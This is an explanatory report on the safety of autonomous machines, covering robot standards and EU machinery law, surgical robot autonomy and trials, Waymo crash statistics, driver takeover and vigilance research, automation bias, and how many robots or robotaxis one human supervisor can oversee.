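No published international standard solves this for factories. According to BSI, the British standards body, the standard for driverless trucks excludes robots that balance actively, ISO 10218 doesn't address the risks of moving around, and the standard for service robots doesn't apply to industry. Novanta reports that work on a new standard, ISO 25785-1, began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which would put publication around mid-2028. In June 2026 ISO listed it as a committee draft. It covers industrial robots that balance on legs or wheels, so it won't settle what a humanoid may do in a shop or a home.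 The revised standard for service robots, ISO 13482, is further along, and ISO listed it as a final draft awaiting approval.

China may be the only country with a complete national standard for humanoid robots, though this claim comes from a trade site, Robot Today, in *Standards and Regulations*. *International Robotic Safety Conference 2025* notes that until there are agreed standards, companies that use two-legged robots bear the risk of injury and damage from falls.

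### The EU Machinery Regulation

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding. The European Union's Machinery Regulation is law and applies to machines placed on the market from 20 January 2027, according to BAuA's *The new European Machinery Regulation*. It replaces a 2006 directive. Mahler (2024), in *Smart Robotics in the EU Legal Framework*, identifies robot autonomy and "self-evolving behaviour" as the regulation's main new subjects. Manufacturers must also protect machines against "corruption", which makes cybersecurity part of machine safety, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated*.

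An outside body must assess six categories of higher-risk machinery before sale. According to a European Parliament summary, two of these involve machine learning: safety components with fully or partially self-evolving behaviour, and machinery with such systems built in. Both categories apply only where the learned system ensures a safety function. They therefore seem to cover a network that detects people and slows the arm, but not one that decides how to grip a bottle.

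Even that is uncertain, because the regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". Intertek (2025), a testing company, asks whether the term covers only systems that keep learning after sale or also those that finished training beforehand. Most learned systems in use are the second kind. If the term covers only the first, a manufacturer could freeze a network, use it to detect people and avoid compulsory outside assessment under these two categories. The Law Society of Ireland reads the wording as covering AI-based safety systems in general. This broader reading seems to fit the regulation's purpose better, since a frozen network can also miss a person, but "evolving" does suggest continued change.

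### Levels of surgical autonomy

Surgical robots need different limits because they have to touch the patient and often cut them. These limits mostly concern who plans the cut and who approves it.

In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) screened 37,981 records and found 49 surgical robots that the US Food and Drug Administration had cleared between 2015 and 2023. They sorted the robots into five levels of autonomy. The descriptions below of the top two levels follow *Artificial Intelligence in Oncologic Thoracic Surgery*.

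| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 1, robot assistance | Moves under the surgeon's continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Performs a preprogrammed action for one task | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon reviews | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Performs a whole procedure with minimal human intervention | 0 |
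| 5, full autonomy | Performs surgery with no human involvement | 0 |

The three robots at level 3 mill bone, take prostate biopsies and harvest hair follicles. Software for the bone-milling robot, TSolution One, plans the operation from the patient's anatomy, and the robot then cuts while the surgeon watches. Bone suits this approach because surgeons can hold it still and it keeps its shape, so the plan is still right when the cutting starts, whereas soft tissue shifts when an instrument pulls on it.

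*Surgery 4.0* puts robotic bone milling at level 4, along with laser eye surgery, where the surgeon sets the parameters and the laser carries out the sequence. The disagreement seems to be about what the levels measure. A bone-milling robot is very independent during that step, but it performs only part of the operation and follows a plan that a surgeon has approved. Lee and colleagues' lower rating is more useful for assigning responsibility because it takes the surgeon's approval into account. They also warn that holding the surgeon responsible for everything may not be adequate for more autonomous machines.

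### The Johns Hopkins gallbladder experiment

Learned controllers might help with soft tissue. In *SRT-H*, a project led from Johns Hopkins University, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a robot to do the clipping and cutting part of a gallbladder removal on organs taken from pigs. Their system has two learned parts. One processes the camera images and produces an instruction in words, either the next step or a correction such as "move the left gripper closer to me". The other turns the instruction and the images into movements of a da Vinci surgical robot, which a surgeon normally controls by hand.

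The robot learned from about 18,000 demonstrations on more than 30 gallbladders, according to the project's website, *SRT-H* (2025). In some, the demonstrator deliberately missed a grasp or misaligned the grippers, then showed the robot how to correct the mistake.

The team then tested the robot on eight gallbladders it had not seen before. It completed all 17 steps on each one without anyone correcting its movements, though it did correct itself. In one video the clip applier closes in on both tubes instead of one, and in another it overshoots its target. Each time, a new instruction from the first part corrects the movement.

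*Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips* reports that people still changed the robot's tools and loaded its clips. In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, the robot moved more smoothly but took about 41% longer. The experiment didn't test the robot with breathing movements, a blocked view or real bleeding. The team added red dye to imitate the look of blood, but the dye didn't reproduce the continuous flow from a cut artery.

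Eight successes out of eight also don't establish that a robot is highly reliable. A robot that failed on 31% of gallbladders would still have about a 5% chance of getting through eight in a row. High reliability is harder to reach in long procedures, because a robot that gets each step right 99% of the time will complete 17 steps without a failure only 84% of the time. Self-correction helps if the robot notices a mistake before it causes lasting damage.

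### Later animal work

*Cosmos-Surg-dVRK* (2025) later tested a single-camera version of the system on nine more pig tissues, again outside the body. The aim was to see whether a simulator could predict how the real robot would perform.

Other teams have moved to live animals. A robot at the Chinese University of Hong Kong pulled tissue aside, picked up gauze and clipped blood vessels, according to the university's own account, *The surgeon's third hand* (2025). In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) recorded 849 demonstrations by fitting sensors to a surgeon's ordinary instruments during operations on four live rabbits. The robot trained on these demonstrations removed the appendix in three of four other rabbits.

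The surgeon chose when the robot moved from one phase to the next, because the phase-recognition software failed with the camera used in the live operations. The team also set fixed limits on the electric cutting tool. Current could flow only if the system was armed, the instrument's jaws were closed, the learned controller's signal had passed a threshold, and the controller had requested the current twice in a row. A human operator could also block the current with an interlock. All the conditions for current to flow could be met while the jaws held the wrong tissue.

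Humanoid robots have also operated on live animals, but only under surgeons' remote control. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* (Liang, Thareja and colleagues, 2026) describes their use to remove gallbladders from two live pigs. In bench tests, the instrument tip strayed about 1.3 millimetres from a straight line but about 10 millimetres from a circle 80 millimetres across. Purpose-built surgical robots are accurate to around a millimetre.

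## How well people make and supervise fast decisions

A surgeon supervising a bone-milling robot has already approved its plan, and the bone stays still while she decides whether to stop the cutter. A driver whose car steers itself down a motorway has neither advantage. He may drive worse than the machine, which is a reason to let it drive, but he may also be bad at noticing its mistakes, and so an unreliable safeguard. Evidence that machines drive well therefore doesn't show that a machine with a human supervisor is safe.

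### Robotaxis compared with human drivers

Waymo provides the best evidence on whether a machine can beat people at fast decisions in public, because its cars drive with nobody at the wheel and it publishes their mileage. The newest comparison that has clearly passed peer review is *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), by Kusano and colleagues at Waymo. It covers 56.7 million miles and compares the cars' rates for eleven types of crash with human rates estimated from police reports and traffic volumes. The largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections, where crashes with a reported injury were 96% less frequent than expected from the human rate (95% confidence interval 87% to 99%).

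Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, in *Do time of day and day of week matter*, extended the comparison to 127 million miles, up to September 2025. They also corrected for when the cars drive. Human crash rates peak between midnight and 4 a.m., and robotaxis do a lot of their driving late at night in dense areas. People who drove at the same times and places would crash 1.41 to 1.71 times as often as the average driver. Against that adjusted benchmark, Waymo's rates were lower by these amounts:

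| Crash outcome | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 82% | 77% to 88% |
| Airbag deployment in any vehicle | 86% | 80% to 93% |
| Serious or fatal injury | 90% | 78% to 100% |

The last interval is the widest because serious crashes are rare. Waymo's public dashboard has since reached 271.3 million miles. Over that distance, Waymo reports 55 fewer serious-injury crashes than the benchmark, a 95% reduction, which works out to about 3 crashes instead of the 58 expected of human drivers.

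All these figures come from the company. The Argument's *We absolutely do know that Waymos are safer than human drivers* defends them, but quotes a supporter who agrees that outside analysis would be more credible and complains that nobody else has done any. In July 2026, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger made their own comparison in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body. No journal has published it yet.

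The three researchers' main difficulty was that companies had to report every scrape to the federal government, while people fail to report more than half of their crashes to the police. They therefore read the companies' crash descriptions and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one. They found 78% of the 736 incidents too minor to report, and counted doubtful cases against Waymo. Waymo was left with 64 crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, or 1.28 per million miles. This was 68% lower (interval 60% to 75%) than the rate of 4.06 for human drivers in the same areas and years. Waymo's injury crashes were 81% less frequent than those of human drivers.

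The evidence is thinner for particular kinds of crash. Teoh and colleagues found three collisions with cyclists, a rate 1.19 times the human one, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 3.69, so Waymo could be much safer for cyclists or much more dangerous. The company's longer record is more informative, with 9 cyclist injury crashes compared with 65 expected from its benchmark. No crash in the study's 50 million miles was fatal, but only about 1.1 fatal crashes would be expected over that distance at the human rate, so a fleet exactly as deadly as human drivers would have had a one-in-three chance of the same record.

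The estimated reduction in injury crashes depends heavily on the human crash rate used for comparison. For San Francisco, Waymo uses 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, while Teoh and colleagues use 1.27. Waymo's rate is higher partly because it includes an estimate for unreported injuries and gives more weight to the parts of the city where its cars drive most. Both adjustments are reasonable, but they help explain why the estimated reduction in San Francisco is 90% on Waymo's figures and 76% on Teoh and colleagues'. Across all cities, the estimates are much closer, at 82% and 81%.

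Some of the reduction in injuries is also due to empty cars rather than to driving, since 31 of the 64 Waymo cars in the institute's sample had no one inside.

Critics' more basic objection is that the average driver is a low standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or texting. Changing Lanes' *Better Than Whom?* describes two stricter benchmarks. Waymo also uses an imaginary driver who is never impaired and always watches the road. Phil Koopman, who has worked on the safety of self-driving cars for decades, prefers a "careful and competent" driver who adjusts to the context. Which benchmark to use depends on the question. A city asking whether robotaxis will reduce injuries should compare them with the people who actually drive there, while a court asking whether a crash was avoidable might reasonably consider what a careful driver would have done.

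Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* (2026) adds that crash counts leave out cars that block emergency vehicles, pass school buses or park in bike lanes. Other companies are harder to assess because, as Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026) points out, inconsistent reporting leaves no common measure. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) works without the missing mileage data by comparing the mix of crash types for every company that files federal reports. Its results are consistent with the reductions that Kusano and colleagues found at intersections and in single-vehicle crashes. However, a company could have a reassuring mix of crashes and still crash too often.

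Impact NYC claimed that Waymo's cars have a significantly higher rate of serious crashes than New York's for-hire fleet, despite having fewer injury crashes overall. Miller, who writes the Changing Lanes newsletter, says the claim is wrong. Serious crashes are so rare that a few cases can change the rate a lot, but a higher rate would be hard to reconcile with the 3 crashes on Waymo's dashboard.

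Waymo's cars very probably crash less often than average human drivers on the city streets where they have operated. This conclusion doesn't apply to freeways, which the crash-rate comparisons exclude, or to cars that need a driver's supervision.

### How long a takeover takes

A driver who has handed over the steering needs time to take it back, because he has to look up, find the hazard, work out what the other cars are doing and choose a response. Researchers usually measure takeover time from the car's takeover request until the driver first deliberately steers or brakes.

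A meta-analysis by Zhang and colleagues (2019) combined 129 studies of driver takeover time, which is how long a driver takes to resume control from an automated vehicle. *Predicting Driver Takeover Time in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2021), which reused their data, reports that these studies supplied 519 takeover times, each the average for one experimental condition. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2025), a review, gives an overall average of 2.72 seconds, with individual averages from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

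At 120 km/h, a car travels 90 metres in the 2.7 seconds an average driver takes to respond to an alert to take over. Braking hard, at 7 metres per second squared, the car needs another 79 metres to stop. If the alert comes when a stationary lorry is 150 metres ahead, an average driver who brakes that hard will still hit it at about 60 km/h.

*Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (2026) cites an experiment by Eriksson and Stanton in which drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over control when there was no emergency, with a long tail of slow responses. At 120 km/h, a car covers 857 metres in 25.7 seconds. Eriksson and Stanton argued that researchers should publish the full distribution of takeover times. Designers need it too, because the average doesn't show how many drivers would miss a ten-second deadline.

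Takeover times depend heavily on circumstances. Zhang and colleagues found that drivers took over faster when the situation was urgent or when the request came as a sound or vibration, and more slowly when they were holding a device or looking at something else. Drivers also responded faster if they had already been through a takeover in the same experiment. This is a problem for the whole literature, because someone in a simulator probably expects something to happen, whereas a commuter may have gone months without a request. *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* reports that times in real cars can differ substantially from those in simulators.

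A driver can take over quickly but badly, for example by swerving within a second into an occupied lane. Besides takeover time, researchers therefore record how sharply drivers steer and brake, how much room they leave around an obstacle, and the time to collision, which is the gap divided by the closing speed. A car 60 metres from an obstacle and closing at 20 metres per second has 3 seconds left.

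All these measurements start from a request. At level 2 there may be none, and the driver has to notice the problem first.

### Watching for something that rarely happens

People notice less the longer they keep watch. During the Second World War, British aircrews spent long flights over the Bay of Biscay watching radar screens for the blips of German submarines. *Workload Transition* recounts that they missed more blips as their watch went on, although they were extensively trained and had every reason to do well. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

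In 1948, Mackworth published results from a simulated radar display called the clock test. A pointer moved round a blank dial in small steps, one each second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Although the task was very easy, detections fell by roughly 10 to 15% within the first half hour and then kept falling gradually over the two-hour session. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement.

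An observer may report fewer signals because she has become less able to tell them from ordinary moments or more reluctant to report them. Signal detection theory separates these causes by measuring her sensitivity as *d*′ = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*). *H* is the share of real signals that she reports, *F* is the share of ordinary moments that she wrongly reports as signals, and *z* converts each share into standard deviations on a normal curve. Suppose she reports 84% of signals with 2% false alarms at the start, and 69% with 0.5% false alarms at the end. Her sensitivity is about 3.05 at the start and 3.07 at the end, so she has only become more reluctant to report signals. If *H* had fallen while *F* stayed at 2%, she would have lost sensitivity.

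Reviewers are sensible to be reluctant to reject a machine's decisions when faults are rare. If a machine gets one decision in a thousand wrong, a reviewer who checks 100,000 decisions, catches 70% of the faults and wrongly rejects only 1% of the good decisions will reject 70 faulty decisions and 999 good ones.

- The machine makes 100 errors. She catches 70 and lets 30 through.
- Of the other 99,900 decisions, she wrongly rejects 999.

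Only 70 of her 1,069 rejections, about one in fifteen, are correct. If she learns from experience, she will learn that the machine is usually right when she disagrees with it. She will then object less often and let more than 30 errors through.

Drivers, unlike people taking the clock test, always have something to look at. Perhaps for this reason, the evidence on cars is less consistent. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload*, report that some earlier studies found partial automation leaves drivers with a poor level of mental workload, while others found about the same level as in ordinary driving. Some also found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the system was on. Lapses do occur. In 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its safety driver was looking away from the road.

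### Losing track of the situation

A driver can be wide awake and still lack situation awareness, which means perceiving the things that matter, understanding them and anticipating what will happen next. People who are driving the car themselves maintain this awareness as a by-product, because they have to check what is behind them before changing lanes. When the car changes lanes by itself, they can skip the check without any immediate consequence.

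Researchers can measure how well people supervise a machine by freezing a simulation without warning, blanking the screen and asking questions, such as where the nearest car is or whether it is catching up. The answers depend partly on memory. Researchers can also introduce a fault and see whether the person notices. This is closer to what a supervisor has to do, but it yields only one or two observations per person before people start to expect faults.

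*Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014), a review of such experiments, found that automation can even improve drivers' situation awareness if they have a reason to look for objects around them, but that awareness was worse than in manual driving when they did something else. The review also found that drivers using adaptive cruise control still have to attend to the road, whereas a highly automated car lets them turn to other tasks. The loss of awareness therefore seems to come less from the automation itself than from what people do with the attention it frees. It's hard to see how a car maker could stop drivers from turning to other tasks, since spare attention is much of what customers pay for.

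### Accepting the machine's answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It can lead to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine raised no alarm, and errors of commission, in which a person follows its bad advice. Researchers usually study it by giving some people an aid that is sometimes wrong and comparing their mistakes with those of people who have no aid. The bias is a serious concern in war. In 2003, American Patriot missile crews shot down allied aircraft that their system had misidentified.

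*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023; journal version 2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft. Some received advice that supposedly came from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little about AI, then levelled off among those who knew the most. Reliance on the AI also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's confidence in themselves, and whether they were told that the aid was highly tested.

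The survey respondents were members of the public, which limits what the results show about soldiers. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared the public with a sample from the United States Military Academy. The military sample was less susceptible to automation bias and had a better-calibrated view of AI. According to the paper, this is the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population, and it suggests that training in decision-making can reduce the risk.

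This is good news, but an experiment can't reproduce the fear and fatigue of an operator who has been awake for twenty hours, and both could weaken a habit of checking. The paper also says that automation bias is only one source of danger, since senior commanders may decide to rely on a flawed system. Even an operator who trusts the system the right amount can't do much if the unit's procedures give him four seconds to disagree.

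### Why better automation can make supervision worse

People supervise a machine better when they see it fail now and then, because the failures keep them alert and in practice. As the machine improves, its supervisors get less practice and have better reason to trust it without checking.

The most cited test of this is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014), who combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They ranked the conditions in each experiment from least to most automated and used Kendall's tau to measure how well that ranking matched the ranking of people's results. Tau is +1 if the rankings match perfectly and −1 if one is the reverse of the other.

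| Measure | Average tau with more automation |
|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | +0.51 |
| Performance after it breaks down and the person takes over | −0.34 |
| Situation awareness | −0.29 |
| Subjective workload | −0.24 (not quite statistically significant) |

More automation therefore went with better results in normal operation and worse results when the automation failed. The pattern was stronger in six experiments that compared automation that analyses information with automation that selects the action, the second and third of the four stages in Parasuraman and colleagues' model. The figures were +0.68 for normal operation and −0.90 for failures. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that choosing the action themselves helps people maintain their understanding of the situation, and that they lose it when the machine chooses.

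The figure of −0.90 is uncertain, partly because only two of those six experiments appear to have measured how people coped after a breakdown. Ranks also show only the direction of an effect, so a tau of −1 could reflect a small loss or a disastrous one. Most of the participants were students. Jamieson and Skraaning object to using such results at all to predict performance in complex workplaces. They argue that complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, and that researchers should derive principles from studying real settings. They seem right that these experiments can't predict the size of the effect in, say, a control room. Their argument gives less reason to doubt that the effect exists, since the same pattern appeared in quite different tasks.

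A more accurate machine can be less safe overall if its supervisor catches a smaller share of its errors. If a machine makes *N* decisions, gets a share *e* of them wrong, and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the errors, then *N* × *e* × (1 − *c*) errors get through. In the earlier example, that was 100,000 × 0.001 × 0.3 = 30. If an upgrade halves the machine's errors from 100 to 50, but the reviewer, who now sees half as many, catches only 30% of them instead of 70%, then 35 get through, five more than before the upgrade.

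This effect is limited, because no more errors can get past the reviewer than the machine makes. If the upgrade had cut the errors to 10, at most 10 could have passed, even if the reviewer had caught none. The danger is in the middle range, where a machine is reliable enough that its supervisor pays less attention but still makes enough errors to need supervision.

### Remedies

Alerts are the simplest remedy, and the takeover studies show that sounds and vibrations work better than a light on the dashboard. But a car can only warn of problems it has detected. A more sensitive system catches more problems but also produces more false alarms. A driver who has heard twenty false alarms may well respond slowly to the next alert.

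**Driver monitoring** checks whether the person supervising the car is paying attention. A camera tracks the driver's eyes and head, or a sensor checks for hands on the wheel, and the car warns him if he looks away or lets go for too long. This should reduce obvious lapses, such as reading a phone, but it can't detect whether he understands what he is looking at. Someone who has stared at the road for an hour may trigger no warning and still miss a stationary lorry.

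**Training** has some support from the experiment at the Military Academy and from the finding that drivers responded faster if they had already been through a takeover. It probably works best when it includes failures of the automation, so that people have seen it give wrong output with no sign of uncertainty. None of the 18 experiments in the 2014 meta-analysis included such training, so some of the losses reported there may be avoidable. Armies and airlines can repeat this training every few months, but most people who buy a car with lane-keeping never receive it.

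**Forced engagement** means deliberately leaving part of the job to a person. In *Task partitioning effects in semi automated human machine system performance* (2014), pilots flew a simulated mission in which a computer located and identified the target. The pilot made the final decision to release the weapon under partial automation but not under full automation. Pilots responded faster on a monitoring task when they made that decision. The paper concludes that pilots should keep control of weapon release.

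The evidence doesn't fully support that conclusion. A faster response shows that the pilots were more alert, but not that they checked whether the computer had identified the right target. Someone who presses a button forty times a day may come to press it out of habit. The designer has to leave the person a task that can't be done without looking, such as choosing between two candidate targets before seeing which one the computer prefers. Such a task takes time, which the person won't have in a fast enough situation.

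Robotaxi companies have chosen to avoid the problems of human supervision by using level 4 cars, which need no supervising driver, although remote staff may help several cars at once. Level 3 removes the supervisory role only partly, and it works only if the request to take over comes early enough for slow drivers as well as average ones.

Without the reviewer, the errors she would have caught get through. In the example, she reduced 100 errors to 30, so the machine would have to become more than three times as reliable to be as safe without her. If she caught only 30% of errors, it would have to become about 1.4 times as reliable. A company that wants to remove the reviewer therefore needs to know what share of errors she catches, which it can measure by planting faults and counting how many she reports.

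## How many robots one person can supervise

Replacing drivers with robotaxis or delivery drones saves little if each vehicle needs its own remote supervisor. Julie Adams, a computer scientist quoted in Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds*, says that deploying delivery drones at scale will require one person to be responsible for many at once. Researchers use the term "fan-out" for the number of robots one person can supervise before performance falls.

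### The basic formula

Suppose a robot can work alone for 10 minutes before it needs help, and helping it takes 30 seconds. Each robot then has a cycle of 630 seconds and needs a person for 30 of them. Since 630 ÷ 30 = 21, one person could in principle look after 21 robots by helping each in turn. In general:

fan-out = (*NT* + *IT*) / *IT* = *NT* / *IT* + 1

*NT*, the neglect time, is how long a person can ignore the robot before its performance drops below an acceptable level. *IT*, the interaction time, is how long the person takes to bring it back up. The 1 stands for the robot she is helping while the other 20 run by themselves.

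How many robots one person can supervise depends heavily on the job. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, point out that nobody can drive two ordinary cars at once, because a car's neglect time (how long it can be left unattended) is close to zero, whereas a manufacturing robot may run for months after a day of setup.

Neglect time is hard to measure. Olsen and Wood first placed simulated robots at random spots, gave them random goals and timed how long they kept going, but the results were consistently too high. Videos showed that people redirected a robot early if they saw it heading for a dead end, and gave it short tasks because they didn't trust it with long ones. In *Fan-Out Revisited*, Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) therefore separate how long a robot can run from how long its supervisor thinks it can. If the supervisor in the example checks each robot every 5 minutes when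 it could run for 10, her fan-out is 11 instead of 21.

### Adding waiting time

The basic formula also assumes that a robot gets help the moment it needs it. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, added the waiting time, *WT*:

fan-out = *NT* / (*IT* + *WT*) + 1

If each robot in the example waits 30 seconds for help, the number of robots one person can supervise falls by nearly half, to 600 ÷ 60 + 1 = 11.

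A robot may wait because the supervisor is busy with another one, or because she hasn't noticed that it needs her. The correction makes more sense for unnoticed problems, because she loses time she could have spent helping. Robots in a queue lose time, but she is working throughout, so she could still attend to all 21, though each would do less work. Cummings and Mitchell present the formula as an upper limit rather than a prediction, and it probably can't be used as more than that.

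Cummings and Mitchell ran a test with 12 people, most of whom had military or flying experience. Each person supervised four simulated drones on half-hour missions against air defences, with 7 events that required a new plan in the easier session and 13 in the harder one. Delays in noticing problems accounted for 63% of the drones' waiting time in the easier session and 72% in the harder one. When they put the measured waiting times from the harder session into the fan-out formula, the predicted number of drones one person could supervise fell by 36% to 67%, depending on how much the software helped.

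The 36% fall came with the most automated version, in which the computer armed and fired weapons unless the operator vetoed it within 30 seconds. Another version recommended changes to the schedule, and some operators became so absorbed in perfecting it that they lost track of the drones. Only three people used each version, so the differences are tentative. Still, people overlooked waiting drones strikingly often for operators with only four to watch.

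### Why averages mislead

With 21 robots, the supervisor in the example is busy every second, and the arrangement works only if their requests come one after another. Real requests bunch together. Three may arrive in the same minute and none in the next five, and she can't use the quiet minutes to answer later requests.

Queueing theory gives a rough idea of the cost. If many robots send requests at random to one person, and the requests vary a lot in length, the average wait is *IT* × *u* / (1 − *u*), where *u* is the share of her time that she is busy. With an average interaction of 30 seconds:

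| Share of time busy | Average wait |
|---|---|
| 50% | 30 seconds |
| 70% | 70 seconds |
| 90% | 4.5 minutes |
| 95% | 9.5 minutes |

If every request took exactly 30 seconds, the waits would be half as long, but they would rise just as steeply near full load. A heavy load also makes people worse at the work itself. Cummings and Mitchell cite several studies in which performance fell significantly once operators were busy more than 70% of the time. A 70% limit would allow 14 robots in the example.

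Switching between robots takes time too, because the supervisor has to work out where the next robot is, what it was doing and what went wrong. An engineer who times interactions with a single robot will miss this extra time. If each switch adds 10 seconds to the 30-second interaction, the basic formula gives 16 robots instead of 21. Olsen and Wood expect interaction time to grow with the number of robots, since the supervisor must check more of them before choosing which to help.

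### Waymo's remote agents

In February 2026, Edward Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Waymo replied on 17 February that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any time, for a fleet of over 3,000 vehicles. About half of its agents are in the United States and half in the Philippines.

The agents respond to requests from the cars rather than passively monitoring them. When a car's software meets an ambiguous situation, it sends a request to a free agent, who might answer a question about the scene or suggest a path round an obstacle. The software keeps driving in the meantime and may reject the advice. In one of Waymo's examples, a car delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. The exchange typically lasts seconds, and the agent then returns to a general pool. Waymo says the software resolves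 the vast majority of requests itself before an agent answers.

These figures give about 43 vehicles per agent, but some of the fleet is always parked, charging or under repair. Waymo's cars were driving about 4 million miles a week, or 24,000 miles each hour across the fleet. At an assumed average of 15 miles per hour, about 1,600 cars were on the road at a time, or 23 per agent. If each request took 30 seconds of an agent's time, the agents would be fully occupied if each vehicle in the fleet made one request every 21 minutes, or if each car on the road made one every 11 minutes.

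The calculation also works without a guess at the cars' speed. Seventy agents could answer 8,400 half-minute requests an hour, or one for every 2.8 miles driven. To keep the agents busy no more than 70% of the time, the cars could send at most one request every 4 miles. The agents could actually handle slightly fewer requests than that, because the 70 include the event response team, which also deals with crashes, the police and towing, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

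The website Human Progress (2026) argues that Waymo's ratio of 70 agents to 3,000 vehicles shows that the cars handle the vast majority of driving situations without human input. That is probably right, since nobody can steer 23 cars at once, and even a half-minute request every 4 miles would involve a person for only about 3% of the driving time. But the ratio would also allow two or three requests per ride, which is more than many passengers might expect. Waymo treats the actual request rate as a trade secret.

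The software's ability to reject a remote agent's advice is also a weaker safeguard than it sounds. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026) cites a federal investigation of a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent gave the car incorrect information. The software can check a suggested path for cyclists, but when it requests help because it can't interpret a scene, it has much less information for detecting a wrong answer.

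### When many cars need help at once

A shared pool of agents handles random requests far better than one person can. If any of 70 agents can take any request, and each is busy 90% of the time, the average wait is about a second, compared with four and a half minutes for an equally busy lone supervisor. (Waymo's real pool is less flexible, because agents may handle only the kinds of request they are certified for.) The pool's advantage disappears when one event affects hundreds of cars at once.

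That happened in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights across much of the city and Waymo cars stopped in the streets. The company later said that its cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that it is safe to go. The power cut caused a spike in these requests, and the resulting backlog delayed the answers, which added to the congestion.

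Such a backlog can form quickly. If 700 cars send requests at once and each request takes half a minute to answer, each of 70 agents has ten to handle, and the last cars wait four and a half minutes before anyone looks at them. Many of those cars will then meet another dark signal a few blocks later. Waymo told Markey two months after the power cut that the average time between a request and an answer was "a matter of seconds". That may well be true, but an average over millions of miles is almost no guide to the wait on a night like that one.

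Later stoppages had other causes as well. Pho (2026), in *Federal lawmaker steps in after S.F. Waymo fiascos*, describes repeated incidents in which Waymo cars stalled, ran out of battery and needed towing, most notoriously on 4 July 2026. Remote advice cannot move a car with a flat battery, so the company also needs enough people on the ground. A four-minute wait may only annoy a passenger, but it could be very serious if a fire engine is stuck behind the car. On 28 July, Congressman Kevin Mullin proposed federal standards meant to keep robotaxis from blocking emergency crews, driving through active crime scenes and backing up intersections.

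### Other operators

All seven companies refused to say how often their remote staff intervene, according to Markey's office. Their replies show that they handle the workload differently.

Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, tracks how busy its remote staff are in real time. If they have too much to do, it calls in more people, transfers work to another centre or reduces the number of robotaxis available. These measures are the most direct answer to the queueing problem, but they can't do much about cars already on the road when traffic lights fail.

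Aurora relies on its driverless trucks to make themselves safe if nobody answers their requests, for example by pulling off the freeway. This makes a long queue of requests less dangerous for Aurora's trucks, provided there is somewhere to pull off. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts with breaks, while those at May Mobility, a shuttle company, get ten minutes off for every 75 minutes worked.

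Tesla gives its remote staff more power than the others do. As a last resort, they can drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour, and while doing so each person can presumably handle only that car. Waymo has a more limited tool for moving a stopped car off a fast road at 2 miles per hour, but as of February 2026 the company had never used it outside training.

Better software doesn't necessarily make each request quicker to answer. At Motional, unusual static obstacles fell from about 90% of remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% in 2026, as the cars became able to get round them without help. That should lengthen the neglect time, but the remaining requests may be stranger and take longer to understand, which would cancel part of the gain.

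Markey's office also worries about network delay, which averages about 100 to 300 milliseconds at the companies that gave figures. That delay could be dangerous when someone is driving a car remotely, but when a stopped car needs advice, it matters much less than whether an agent is free.

A regulator could set a fixed ratio of robots to supervisors. Human Progress reports that China long required about one remote safety operator for every three robotaxis, partly to protect taxi drivers' jobs, and has since relaxed the rule. A fixed ratio is easy to check, but it doesn't account for how often the cars need help. One person might have little to do while supervising 40 cars that rarely need help, yet could be overwhelmed by three that all need it every minute.

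### One person and a hundred robots

The best-known trial of a much higher ratio comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that tested swarms of ground robots and drones at army urban training sites. Its final exercise involved more than 100 vehicles. In *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied the workload of the people commanding the swarms.

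As Adams explains in engineers.scot's *Swarm of more than 100 drones controlled by one person* (2024), the commander picked a "play", much as an American football quarterback does, and could make minor adjustments to it. Software then worked out what each vehicle should do, so the commander didn't steer any of them. During the trials, commanders reported their workload, stress and fatigue every 10 minutes. In the final exercise, the researchers also used physiological measurements to estimate workload between those reports.

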